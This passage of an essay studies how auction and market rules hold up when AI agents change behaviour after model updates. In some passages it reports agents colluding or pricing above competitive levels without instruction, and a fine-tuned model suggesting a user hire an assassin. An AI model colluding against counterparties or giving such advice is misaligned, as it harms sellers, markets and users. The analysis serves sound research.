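# Mechanism design for AI agents whose behaviour changes with model updates

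## What market rules assume about participants, and what a model update changes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired result, such as giving an item to whoever values it most, and looks for rules that produce it when participants pursue their own interests. It covers auctions, matching schemes, online marketplaces and reputation systems. Leonid Hurwicz initiated the theory in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel economics prize for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. They had people and firms in mind, but some participants are now AI agents, programs built on a large language model that bid, bargain or set prices on someone's behalf. A new version of the model can suddenly change how such a program behaves. Whether a market's rules still work after the update depends on what their designer assumed about the participants.

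### One auction, before and after an update

The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) describes a mechanism, as Hurwicz defined it, as a game in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the messages are bids, which participants can't see from one another. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

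Suppose three agents value the item at 40, 65 and 90. Each value is that agent's type, meaning what it privately knows or wants. A strategy is a plan that turns a type into a message, such as "bid the full value". If all three follow that plan, the agent with the value of 90 wins, pays 65 and gains 25.

No agent can do better than by bidding its true value. The 90 agent's bid decides whether it wins but doesn't affect what it pays, so cutting the bid to 70 saves nothing, and cutting it to 60 loses the auction and the gain of 25. The 65 agent could win only by bidding above 90, and would then pay 90 for something worth 65 to it. The same reasoning works for any values and any rival bids, so economists call the auction strategy-proof, meaning that telling the truth is a best choice whatever the others do. The three truthful bids are also an equilibrium, a set of messages (here, bids) in which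 no agent gains by changing only its own. Equilibrium is the weaker property because it takes the other messages as given.

Now change the model behind some or all of the agents, so that they bid below their values.

| Case | Bids of the 40, 65 and 90 agents | Winner | Price | Value realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bid their value | 40, 65, 90 | 90 agent | 65 | 90 |
| All bid 20% below | 32, 52, 72 | 90 agent | 52 | 90 |
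| All bid 30% below | 28, 45.5, 63 | 90 agent | 45.5 | 90 |
| Only the 90 agent bids 30% below | 40, 65, 63 | 65 agent | 63 | 65 |

If every agent shades its bid by the same percentage, the seller earns less, but the item still goes to the agent that values it most. If only the 90 agent shades by 30%, it bids 63 and loses to the 65 agent. The value realised falls from 90 to 65, so efficiency (the value participants obtain, as a share of the most they could obtain) drops from 100% to 72%. A mixed population can therefore do more damage than a uniform change of the same size. The damage is also harder to spot from the price alone, which falls by 13 in the second row, where efficiency is intact, but by only 2 in the last.

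Mixing versions is not always harmful, though. If only the agent with value 90 had shaded its bid by 20%, it would have bid 72 and still won. It would lose only if it shaded by about 28% or more, which would take its bid below 65. A uniform change can also misallocate the item if it doesn't preserve the order of the bids. For example, if a new model never bids above 60, the agents with values 65 and 90 tie, and a coin toss may decide the winner. The allocation is reliably efficient only if higher values still produce higher bids, both within a version and across versions.

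The theorem still holds, and truthful bidding is still the best choice for every agent in the table, including the one that no longer bids truthfully. But the theorem is only about which bid is best. Predicting what participants will do also requires assuming that they choose the best bid, and with AI agents, whether that assumption is true depends on the model version.

Part of the guarantee survives the 90 agent's update. The 40 and 65 agents have no reason to change their bids, because bidding truthfully is their best choice whatever the others bid. An ordinary first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, lacks this protection. Suppose two bidders each think the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. If an update makes one of them bid only 30% of its value, it will never bid more than 30. A rival with a value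 of 90 that keeps bidding 45 then overpays by 15, so its old strategy is no longer its best.

### Objective, way of playing, ability

"The agent changed" can mean at least three things, and they break different assumptions.

An update may alter the agent's objective. If the new version of a purchasing agent puts more weight on closing quickly and less on price, the agent's type has changed although its owner's has not. The designer had assumed that the party sending the message was the party whose welfare counts, and perhaps also that types would keep coming from the distribution used to set the reserve price (the lowest price at which the seller will sell). No auction rule can fix a failure of the first assumption. If the agent of the owner who values the item at 90 starts acting as though it were worth 63, it will truthfully bid 63 and lose, even though the auction worked as designed. *An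 Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, compares building an agent to writing an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify every preference in advance. So even if agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

An update can also leave the agent's objective unchanged but alter how it bids, as in the table. This violates the assumption that participants find and follow their best strategy. The auctioneer cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives a bid of 63 in both. Explaining the auction rule to the agent might stop it from shading its bid, but would not correct a mistaken value.

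*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly lists where language-model agents depart from classical theory, which assumes fixed types from a known distribution. The agents' preferences depend on the prompt, their reasoning about contingencies is limited, and strategic behaviour such as pricing above the competitive level emerges without any instruction to collude. Reassuringly, in the paper's measurements, rewording the prompt rarely reversed an agent's ordering of nearby options in well-designed mechanisms. But that result covers only one agent's own ranking, and the failure in the auction above was in the ranking between agents.

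Third, an update can change what the agent is able to do. Strategy-proofness protects against a bidder who deviates alone. If a more capable model lets the 65 and 90 agents find each other and make a deal, the 65 agent stays out, the price drops to 40, and the pair have 25 to share at the seller's expense. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents able to read each other's source code could sustain cooperation even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player acting alone does better to defect. Agents may not even need to communicate, since learning agents can arrive at collusion through the learning process itself, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey adds that classical notions of strategy-proofness for coalitions do not capture this. An agent can also lose abilities, for instance when a software fault makes it lose track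 of its earlier reasoning.

Economists have a theory of types that change over time. The same survey lists it among the field's main lines of research since 2006, separately from the work on algorithms and language models as participants. The theory helps with the first kind of change if the designer can model how types change. But an update can alter all three at once, and the designer has no model of how they will change.

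### How updates arrive

"Model update" here means any change that can alter an agent's behaviour, whether to the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's request), its fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or the surrounding software. In practice, these changes differ in who makes them and whether the deployer, the person or firm running the agent, learns of them in time to test.

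The easiest case is an announced version, where a provider releases a model under a new name and deployers move to it when they are ready. However, deployers do not always get to choose, even when a version is announced. According to its release notes (Google, 2026), Google automatically routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026, eight weeks after the older model's general release, so deployers who did nothing that day got a different model. Providers also offer some names that are meant to be redirected to newer models. Google changed the target of the name for its latest Flash model in January 2026 and again in May.

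Silent changes are harder to deal with than disclosed ones. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent change as one that materially affects behaviour but isn't publicly disclosed. This includes changes to safety classifiers, routing and system prompts, even if the model's weights (its learned parameters) stay the same. None of the nine providers it examined published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one in the provider's safety evaluation. A stable name is also weak evidence that a model hasn't changed, since DeepSeek kept one model name through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

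A dated, supposedly fixed version is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes product drift, where the same name starts returning a different model, from version drift, where the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is served. He reran a 2025 audit of investment decisions a year later on the only model still available under its original dated name, and found that the pattern of bias had shifted significantly. He could not establish why, partly because the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered.

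*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which programs call a model) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected unannounced changes across 29 of them. The count shows that providers make changes often, but not how many of those changes would change a bid, because the method detects even very small shifts in a model's output probabilities.

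Prompt edits and software settings can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding product: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to keep answers short. Customers who called the same models directly were unaffected. So two agents running the same model version could have behaved differently that month because of the software around them. At first the company struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problem.

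Fine-tunes usually reach fewer agents, but their effects can spread well beyond the task. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. A firm that fine-tunes its purchasing agent on contract formatting, for example, has no good reason to assume that the agent will still bargain as it did before.

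### Why many agents change together

Human bidders also change their habits, but mostly one at a time and in different directions. Agents that call the same model name all get the same update at the same time, whoever owns them, and they tend to err in the same direction.

Averaging many agents' price estimates removes less error when their mistakes are correlated. Suppose each of *n* agents misjudges a price with standard deviation σ, and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]. With 100 agents and σ = 10, the average is typically off by 1 if the errors are independent, but by about 7 if ρ = 0.5, and adding more agents then barely helps. Hadfield and Koh argue that the same is true of whole economies, where mistakes do not cancel out in the aggregate if firms copy the same agent. They give three conditions under which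 mistaken purchases by AI agents leave prices undistorted: each buyer is small, the mistakes average zero, and the mistakes are independent of each other. A shared update could violate the last two conditions.

Correlated behaviour can help or harm a market. In the simulated financial market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable models behaved more alike. This improved prices when their shared reasoning was accurate, but became a liability when they shared misinformation.

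A provider's update usually leaves changed agents bidding against unchanged ones, as in the table's last row, rather than moving the whole market uniformly, as in the harmless rows. Agents that use the updated model name switch together, while those on another provider's model, a pinned version or privately hosted weights do not change. Even users of the same model can split. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it for another 143 days.

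### Updates nobody aimed at the market, and updates somebody chose

Most of the changes described so far had nothing to do with any auction. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers modify models for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons. A market designer can treat such a change roughly as a random shock because, although it may do harm, nobody selected it for its ability to exploit the rules.

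When deployers try several models in a market and keep the most profitable one, the market's rules shape which models take part. This selection is benign in a one-off second-price auction, because truthful bidding serves the owner best and a model that bids below its true value loses items it should have won. It may be harmful in bargaining. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often gains by delegating to an agent less eager to reach agreement, and that AI makes such an agent easier to obtain; if everybody does this, deals that would have benefited both sides can collapse.

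The two kinds of update can also occur together. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulates bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games among 13 models. Developers release models for their own reasons, and the players then choose among the models strategically. After 43% to 53% of releases, the market rules that had been best for the regulator no longer were.

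### How long a finding lasts

All this limits what testing agents can teach us. Hadfield and Koh warned in 2025 that what economists know about current agents "may no longer hold true for future generations", so they concentrated on features that do not depend on the details of a model, such as the ease of copying it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has since reported differences between generations as well as between providers. The market's own software may not reveal that a finding is out of date. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) observes that swapping the model could alter the incentives in every negotiation running on it with no signal at the protocol layer. Part of Hadfield and Koh's own chapter became outdated while they were revising it. The September 2025 version supported their doubts about agents' rationality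 with a test of strategic reasoning on which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33% better than guessing. By December they had removed that figure from the introduction but kept the warning about future generations.

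## Theory: rules that hold for any distribution of types, and rules that follow it

If findings about agents go out of date this quickly, a designer can try to write rules that don't use them. Economists had this idea long before AI agents existed, because they doubted that any designer knows the participants well enough. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) takes it from Robert Wilson, who argued in 1985 that trading rules "should not rely on features of the agents' common knowledge", such as their estimates of what others will pay. Two years later he wrote that game theory would progress through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" its analyses require. Economists call this the Wilson doctrine and usually read it as a demand for rules that don't depend on fine details. Model updates strengthen the case for such rules, because a detail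 that is right when the designer writes them can be wrong a month later.

The alternative is to fit the rules to the distribution of types and revise them as participants change. This can earn more, but it requires some knowledge of how participants change.

### A reserve price before and after an update

In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out which auction earns a seller the most on average if the seller knows the distribution of bidders' values. That auction's revenue can be used to measure what knowing the distribution is worth. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) describes the optimal auction for bidders whose values come independently from one distribution, which is a second-price auction with a reserve price. The winner pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. If F(p) is the probability that a value is at most p, the best reserve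 is the p that maximises p(1 − F(p)), the price times the chance that a single buyer would accept it.

If two bidders' values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and there is no reserve, the price is the lower value, which averages 1/3. The formula gives a reserve of 0.5. With that reserve, both values are below 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the item goes unsold. Half the time exactly one value is above 0.5, and that bidder pays 0.5. In the remaining quarter both are above 0.5, and the winner pays the lower value, which then averages 2/3. Expected revenue is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, a quarter more than without the reserve.

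Now suppose an update halves what the agents are willing to pay, so their values run from 0 to 0.5. The old reserve earns nothing. An auction without a reserve earns 1/6, and the new best reserve, 0.25, earns 5/24. The table adds the case where the update affects only one of the two agents.

| Average revenue | Both values 0 to 1 | One agent moved to 0 to 0.5 | Both moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
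| Reserve of 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.260 | 0.208 |
| Reserve of 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Third bidder, no reserve | 0.500 | 0.292 or 0.396 | 0.250 |

A seller that had set a reserve of 0.25 from the start would have given up 10% of its revenue before the update and needed no correction afterwards. The middle column, where only one agent has updated, is more misleading because the old reserve still earns more than no reserve. A seller comparing the two during a gradual rollout would keep the old reserve, and then lose every sale when the other agent updated.

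No single reserve is optimal in that column. Myerson's general auction converts each bid b into a virtual bid, b − (1 − F(b))/f(b), where f is the density of that bidder's values, and awards the item to the highest virtual bid above zero. Here the unchanged agent's virtual bid is 2b − 1 and the updated agent's is 2b − 0.5, so the unchanged agent beats its rival only by bidding at least 0.25 more. This auction would earn about 0.323, but the auctioneer has to know which agent runs on which version. The auctioneer must also sometimes give the item to the lower bidder, and Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen cite this as an example of why such auctions may be too opaque to deploy. The handicap also gives the owner of an unchanged agent a reason to pass it off as an updated one.

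### Auctions that need no distribution

The last row of the table illustrates a theorem that Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996. As *Beyond Regularity* (2024) states it, a second-price auction with one extra bidder and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction without that bidder. The theorem requires all values to be drawn independently from the same regular distribution, meaning one in which a higher bid never has a lower virtual bid. In the example, the second-price auction with the extra bidder uses the same rules before and after the update. It earns 1/2 before the update, when the optimal auction without that bidder earns 5/12, and 1/4 after it, when the optimal auction earns 5/24.

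The proof uses a mechanism that runs the optimal auction among the original bidders and, if nobody meets the reserve, gives the item to the newcomer for free. This mechanism earns exactly the optimal revenue and always allocates the item. Among mechanisms that always allocate the item, none earns more from identical regular bidders than the second-price auction without a reserve, because that auction always chooses the bidder with the highest virtual bid. So the second-price auction with the newcomer earns at least as much as the optimal auction without the newcomer.

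For a market of AI agents, this suggests putting effort into attracting another bidder instead of estimating a distribution that the next update may change. But the result requires the bidders to be identical. In the table's middle column, a third bidder on the old version brings revenue to 0.396, above the 0.323 of Myerson's auction, but a third bidder on the new version brings it only to 0.292. The general guarantee is also much weaker when bidders differ. *The Vickrey Auction with a Single Duplicate Bidder Approximates the Optimal Revenue* (2019) proves that adding a copy of the right bidder secures at least 0.108 of the optimum in the worst case, though the example does far better. *Beyond Regularity* uses an easier benchmark, the revenue from the best single reserve for the original bidders. With a well-chosen duplicate, the plain auction earns at least that much, even if the seller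 choosing the reserve knows every distribution.

An auctioneer that can't find another bidder can still run an auction without knowing the distribution of values. An auction is prior-independent if its rules contain no information about that distribution. Economists judge it by its revenue as a share of what the optimal auction for the actual distribution would earn. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026), a review, reports that the second-price auction guarantees a share of 1 − 1/n with n bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution. That is half with two bidders and 90% with ten. The guarantee follows from Bulow and Klemperer's result that the second-price auction with n bidders earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n − 1, since removing one of the n bidders reduces the optimal auction's revenue by at most 1/n.

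*Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (2015) improves slightly on the 1 − 1/n guarantee by sometimes inflating the price. For two bidders, *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) finds the best truthful rule among those that scale with the bids. This rule runs a plain second-price auction about 81% of the time. Otherwise, the higher bidder must pay about 2.45 times the lower bid or go without. This raises the guarantee only from 50% to about 52%, but it is useful because the rival's bid takes the place of the reserve. If an update halves every value, the prices halve too and nobody has to change a setting.

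Most of this security comes from competition. Hartline considers a seller facing a single buyer whose value could have any distribution between 1 and an upper limit h. The seller's best choice depends on what it wants to protect. With h = 10, his formulas give the following.

| The seller protects | Price it posts | Lowest revenue | Lowest share of the optimum | Largest loss against an informed seller |
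|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue | Always 1 | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| Share of the optimum | Random, from 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 30% | 7.0 |
| Maximum loss | Random, from 3.7 to 10 | 0 | 0% | 3.7 |

In the middle row, the seller posts a price of 1 with probability 0.30 and otherwise picks a higher price, with higher prices being less likely. A buyer with value v then brings in 0.30v on average, whatever v is. This is the only row where the seller's average share of the value stays the same wherever an update moves it, but the seller gives up as much as 70% of what it could earn by knowing the value. Hartline prefers this row when values may change scale, as seems to happen when an update multiplies or divides willingness to pay. A seller that mainly fears a collapse in values may reasonably prefer the first row. The last row would be a poor choice for that seller, because a buyer with a value below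 3.7 never buys.

Worst-case reasoning can also leave many mechanisms tied for best, including some that are never better than another mechanism and sometimes worse. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, breaks the ties by comparing the next-worst case, then the one after that. This leads to efficient rules in auctions, but not when a profit-maximising firm supplies a public good. In a large group, such a firm provides the good with appreciable probability only when nearly everybody values it highly.

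In practice, sellers know something about their bidders. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, study a seller that knows one summary figure. If the seller knows only the average second-highest value, the plain second-price auction offers the best revenue guarantee of any mechanism, and the guarantee equals that average. This figure is the average price in past second-price auctions with truthful bidders and no reserve. If the seller knows only the average highest value, it should draw its reserve at random, because a fixed reserve loses too much revenue if many values are just below it, as in the example, where the update left every value below 0.5. These guarantees hold for every distribution consistent with the figure, but the figure comes from past auctions, and an update can change it. In the example,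 the update lowers the average second-highest value from 1/3 to 1/6, which lowers the guarantee by the same amount.

### When beliefs change and values do not

An update can change what agents expect of one another without changing their values. These expectations don't matter to bidders in a second-price auction, but they do in auctions designed to exploit them. An example in *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors* (Pham and Yamashita, 2023) shows what a seller can gain and lose with such an auction.

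Two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2. A third of the time both values are 1, a third of the time both are 2, and otherwise they differ. In a second-price auction, the seller earns 4/3 on average. Suppose the seller adds a side bet, using a construction Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean published in the 1980s. Each bidder receives 1/3 if its rival reports 1 and pays 2/3 if its rival reports 2. A bidder with value 1 knows that its rival probably has value 1 too, and breaks even on the bet on average. A bidder with value 2 loses 1/3 on average, which is exactly what it expects to gain from the auction. The seller therefore collects the winning bidder's entire value, which averages 5/3.

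Next, Pham and Yamashita shift the bidders' beliefs. Each possible value moves by no more than a tiny amount, but the shift makes each bidder certain of its rival's value. A bidder with a value of exactly 1 is now certain that its rival's is almost 2, and a bidder with a value of exactly 2 is certain that its rival's is also 2. Both expect to lose the side bet, so they stay out, and revenue drops from 5/3 to zero, although the true distribution of values has not changed. The plain auction would still have earned 4/3.

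An ordinary update is unlikely to produce beliefs this contrived. But Pham and Yamashita prove that even if the seller assumes everybody's beliefs are nearly right, no auction guarantees more revenue than the best strategy-proof one. This holds however small the differences the seller allows for between its own prior beliefs and those of the bidders.

The general theory starts with Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005). They asked which rules work for all possible beliefs, including beliefs about other participants' beliefs. Write θ for the list of everybody's types, f(θ) for the outcome the rule assigns to it and u for an agent's utility. The rule is ex post incentive compatible if, for every agent i, every θ and every false report θᵢ′,

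uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θ),

where θ₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' types. In words, an agent that later learned everybody's type would not regret having told the truth, provided that the others told the truth too.

In what Bergemann and Morris call separable environments, a rule works for all beliefs if and only if it passes this test. Separable environments include those where the designer wants one definite outcome for each list of types, and those where the designer can set money payments freely. A rule that passes the test works for all beliefs because if the truth is best for every possible list of rival types, it is also best on average, whatever weights an agent puts on those lists. Conversely, a rule that works for all beliefs must work when an agent is certain of its rivals' types. Truth-telling is best for that agent only if the inequality holds at those types, and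 the same argument applies to every other list.

When each agent's value depends only on its own type, ex post incentive compatibility is the same as strategy-proofness, which is a strong reason to prefer strategy-proof rules in markets where an update may change agents' beliefs. When values are interdependent, ex post incentive compatibility is weaker than strategy-proofness. For example, if agents are bidding for an item they might resell, one agent's information affects what the item is worth to the others. Truthful reporting is then a best choice only if the other agents also report truthfully, so an update that makes one agent misreport can remove the others' incentive to be truthful.

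A mechanism with a truthful equilibrium can also have bad ones, so rational participants may not report truthfully. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* gives the condition Bergemann and Morris found in 2009 for ruling this out in a simple case, where an agent's value is its own type plus γ times the sum of everybody else's. A truthful equilibrium needs only γ < 1, but ruling out other rational play needs |γ| < 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents. With 11 bidders, |γ| must be below 0.1, and the limit tightens as more join, so a market can lose this protection just by growing.

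The equivalence can fail when payments have to balance, as on a platform that passes buyers' money to sellers and can't add its own. For trade between one buyer and one seller, Hartline reports that tossing a coin to decide who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer secures at least half the gains from trade that the best mechanism tailored to the distribution could achieve. Hartline also reports that no mechanism in which both sides report their types truthfully guarantees any fixed share of those gains. The coin toss's appeal for AI agents is that the designer needs no distribution, but the proposer still needs one to decide what to offer. The agents therefore have to keep up with updates instead of the designer, and an agent that still expects the old version of its counterpart may make an offer that the counterpart refuses.

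In *Foundations of dominant strategy mechanisms* (2007), Chung and Ely study whether a seller can increase revenue by eliciting bidders' beliefs about one another. The seller knows the distribution of values but not these beliefs, and judges each auction by its revenue under the beliefs that are worst for the seller. Under a regularity condition, that seller does best with a strategy-proof auction. Chung and Ely also found a counterexample for the case where all beliefs must derive from one shared prior, and Pham and Yamashita's theorem shows how little disagreement is enough to restore the result.

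Zhang and Zhou (2026) generalize this in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* to the principle that a designer should often use only the information it has reliable beliefs about. One condition is that agents who differ only in ways the designer has no reliable beliefs about are all tempted by the same misreport. If they are tempted by different misreports, the designer can sometimes gain by sorting them, so a market with several dissimilar model versions may not meet this condition.

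Strategy-proofness doesn't solve the first problem in this section, though. Myerson's auction with its reserve of 0.5 is strategy-proof, so truthful bidding remains optimal whatever bidders believe about each other, but the auction still earns nothing once all values drop below 0.5.

### Rules that follow a changing type

A designer can also ask participants for new reports as their types change. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes three such constructions. One is the dynamic pivot mechanism of Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki, in which each agent pays, in every period, the cost that its presence imposes on the others. Its net gain equals what it adds to everyone's total gain, so it has no reason to misreport or leave. When periods are unconnected, the mechanism is a repeated second-price auction, which needs no forecast of updates.

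The mechanism needs a forecast of future values when a decision today limits what is possible tomorrow. Suppose agent A wants a machine for two days, for a job worth 100. Agent B values the machine at 30 today, and the designer expects B to value it at 50 tomorrow. A gets the machine, pays 80 and gains 20. If B's model is updated overnight and B's value tomorrow turns out to be 90, giving the machine to B on both days would have produced 120. B can report the new value promptly and truthfully, but the machine is already committed to A. To decide correctly on the first day, the designer needed to know how likely such an update was and how it would change B's value.

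Susan Athey and Ilya Segal built an efficient dynamic mechanism whose payments balance in every period, so it needs no outside subsidy. It relies on the same kind of forecast. The usual versions of both constructions also assume that agents' types change independently, given past decisions, which is false when agents share a model and receive its updates on the same day.

For revenue, the central result is a formula by Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka. It states how fast an agent's expected total payoff V must rise with its initial type θ₀ if the agent is to report honestly:

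dV/dθ₀ = E[Σ δᵗ Iₜ ∂uₜ/∂θₜ].

Here δ is the discount factor and uₜ is the agent's utility in period t. The impulse response Iₜ measures how much a small change in the initial type affects the type in period t. If each period's type is κ times the previous one plus noise, then Iₜ = κᵗ.

Suppose an agent receives one unit of a service per period, worth θₜ to it, with δ = 0.9. The sum is 1/(1 − 0.9κ), which is about 5.3 for κ = 0.9 and 1.8 for κ = 0.5. An agent whose type is one unit higher today must therefore be 5.3 better off over time if types are persistent, but only 1.8 if they fade quickly. If κ is 0.9 but an update in period 5 replaces the agent's type with an unrelated one, the initial type stops mattering from then on and the correct figure is 3.4. A payment schedule built on 5.3 would give an agent that knew the update was coming a reason to misreport from the first period.

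In principle, a designer could treat updates as random events, and might even know their dates, since some providers announce them. But the designer still wouldn't know the distribution of types after an update, and past updates are weak evidence of it. Dynamic mechanisms are better suited to changes that are much easier to forecast, such as those in a purchasing agent's remaining budget or stock.

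The assumption that agents can report the change is no safer, since an agent whose objective has drifted from its owner's will report the wrong objective even when it is honest. The rules must also allow the agent to report the change. If a mechanism accepts only one number per period, an agent can't report that it now cares about speed as well as price. The theory is incomplete even without updates. According to the survey, economists have no general conditions under which ruling out small misreports also rules out large ones.

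### Learning a price while bidders change

A designer without a model of change can re-estimate the best price from recent data, if there is enough of it. According to the same survey, the number of past observations a seller needs to come within a fraction ε of the optimal revenue from n regular bidders grows roughly as n/ε³. Cutting the tolerated shortfall from 10% to 5% therefore takes about eight times as many auctions, all under the current distribution. If updates come every few months, a busy advertising exchange can relearn its reserve price many times between updates, while a market with one auction a day may never collect enough data before the next one.

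Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi showed in 2014 how much continual drift limits a learner. When their result is applied to pricing, a seller picks a price from a fixed list in each of T rounds, and the expected revenue from those prices can change by a total of at most V, the variation budget. Even with the best possible method, the seller's worst-case total loss, compared with always posting the best current price, grows as V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

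The rate comes from a trade-off over how much history to use. If the seller estimates from the last W rounds, it loses about 1/√W per round to sampling error. The best price moves by about V/T per round, so the seller also loses about WV/T per round from using old data. These losses are equal when W is about (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss per round is then about (V/T)^(1/3). With 10,000 rounds and V = 1, leaving constants aside, the total loss is about 460, against 100 if nothing changes.

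An overnight update may be easier to handle than slow drift of the same total size. If the seller notices the jump at once, it can discard its data and start again. It would then lose about 140 if the jump came halfway through the 10,000 rounds. Detecting the jump is the hard part, and is a separate statistical problem.

*Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Renato Paes Leme, Balasubramanian Sivan, Yifeng Teng and Pratik Worah, 2021) studies a single buyer whose value changes by limited steps, either at random or in the way that is worst for the seller. The seller's knowledge of that value soon goes out of date, so the seller has to keep alternating between testing prices and selling. Repeated model updates have a similar effect on a market, but there is no known limit on how much each one can change.

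All these methods treat the buyer's responses as honest, but a buyer that will return has a reason to mislead the seller. Suppose a seller offers an item at 50 today and another tomorrow, at 75 if the buyer accepts today's offer and at 25 if it refuses. A buyer with a value of 90 for each item gains 40 today and 15 tomorrow by accepting, or nothing today and 65 tomorrow by refusing. Refusing is better unless the buyer discounts tomorrow's gain by more than 20%. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the value is below 50 and lowers its price, just as it would after a real fall in values.

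Economists call this the ratchet effect, from Soviet planners who raised a factory's target whenever it did well and so taught managers to hold back. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* credits Martin Weitzman with the first formal model, in 1980. The usual remedy is to stop a bidder's behaviour from affecting its own future price, for example by setting its reserve from the other bidders' past bids. That works well if the bidders are unrelated, but much less well if one firm runs fifty of the agents, since each refusal then lowers the price for the other forty-nine. The agents don't have to plan this, because owners who select models by profit will tend to keep one that refuses early offers. If many owners choose the same model, the other bidders whose bids set the reserve will be holding back as well.

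### Low values or low bids

The ratchet effect is still a rational response to the seller's rule, so the theory can predict it. All the guarantees in this section allow values or beliefs to change but assume that participants act on them optimally. Suppose the update in the reserve-price example had left both agents' values between 0 and 1 and only made them bid half of what the item is worth to them. The bids would be the same as if the values had halved, so a seller that re-estimated its reserve would move it to 0.25 in both cases.

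But the plain second-price auction would now earn 1/6, which is 40% of the optimal revenue for the true values (5/12) and below the 50% that the auction guarantees with two bidders. Adding a third bidder who also bids half its value would raise revenue only to 1/4, so Bulow and Klemperer's comparison fails too.

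## Theory: participants who do not play the predicted strategy

The 50% guarantee failed in that example because it covers many distributions of values but only one way of bidding. Other guarantees allow more imperfect play. Each still depends on an assumption, such as that an agent can recognise an easy choice or that most agents are playing well, and an update can undermine that too.

### Making the best choice easier to see

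In a strategy-proof auction, an agent doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, but it still has to work out that bidding truthfully is best. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* describes two stricter classes of rules. Obviously strategy-proof rules suit agents that can't reason case by case about what rivals might do, and strongly obviously strategy-proof rules suit agents that also can't plan ahead.

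Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defines the first class. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, with both judged from the earliest point at which the two strategies would act differently.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, and that bidder pays the price at which its last rival quit. If three agents value the item at 40, 65 and 90, the agent with the value of 90 wins and pays 65, as in the sealed-bid second-price auction. When the price is 50, that agent gains nothing if it quits. If it stays and plans to quit at 90, its worst outcome is also to gain nothing. Once the price passes 90, it should quit, because the best it can do by staying is to gain nothing.

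Suppose an agent in a sealed-bid second-price auction values the item at 90 and is choosing between bids of 90 and 100. Bidding 100 looks better if the agent compares only the best result of that bid, a win at a price near zero, with the worst result of bidding 90, which is losing. The agent sees the mistake only by going through the possible rival bids. If the highest is 50, both bids win at a price of 50, but if it is 95, only the bid of 100 wins, at a loss of 5. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out that William Vickrey argued for the sealed-bid format by way of the ascending one.

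Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent that knows the possible outcomes of each action, but can't compare actions case by case, can still recognise it as dominant. An update that weakens an agent's reasoning, like the lower default effort in Anthropic's coding product, should therefore do less harm in a clock auction, which has an obviously dominant strategy.

People find the clock easier. Li had 144 students play in groups of four and measured how far the second-highest bid was from the second-highest value. In the first five rounds, the average gap was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. In the next five, it was $4.99 and $1.77. For comparison, a winner among truthful bidders would have earned about $4. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) and *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) have since tested language models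 in both formats.

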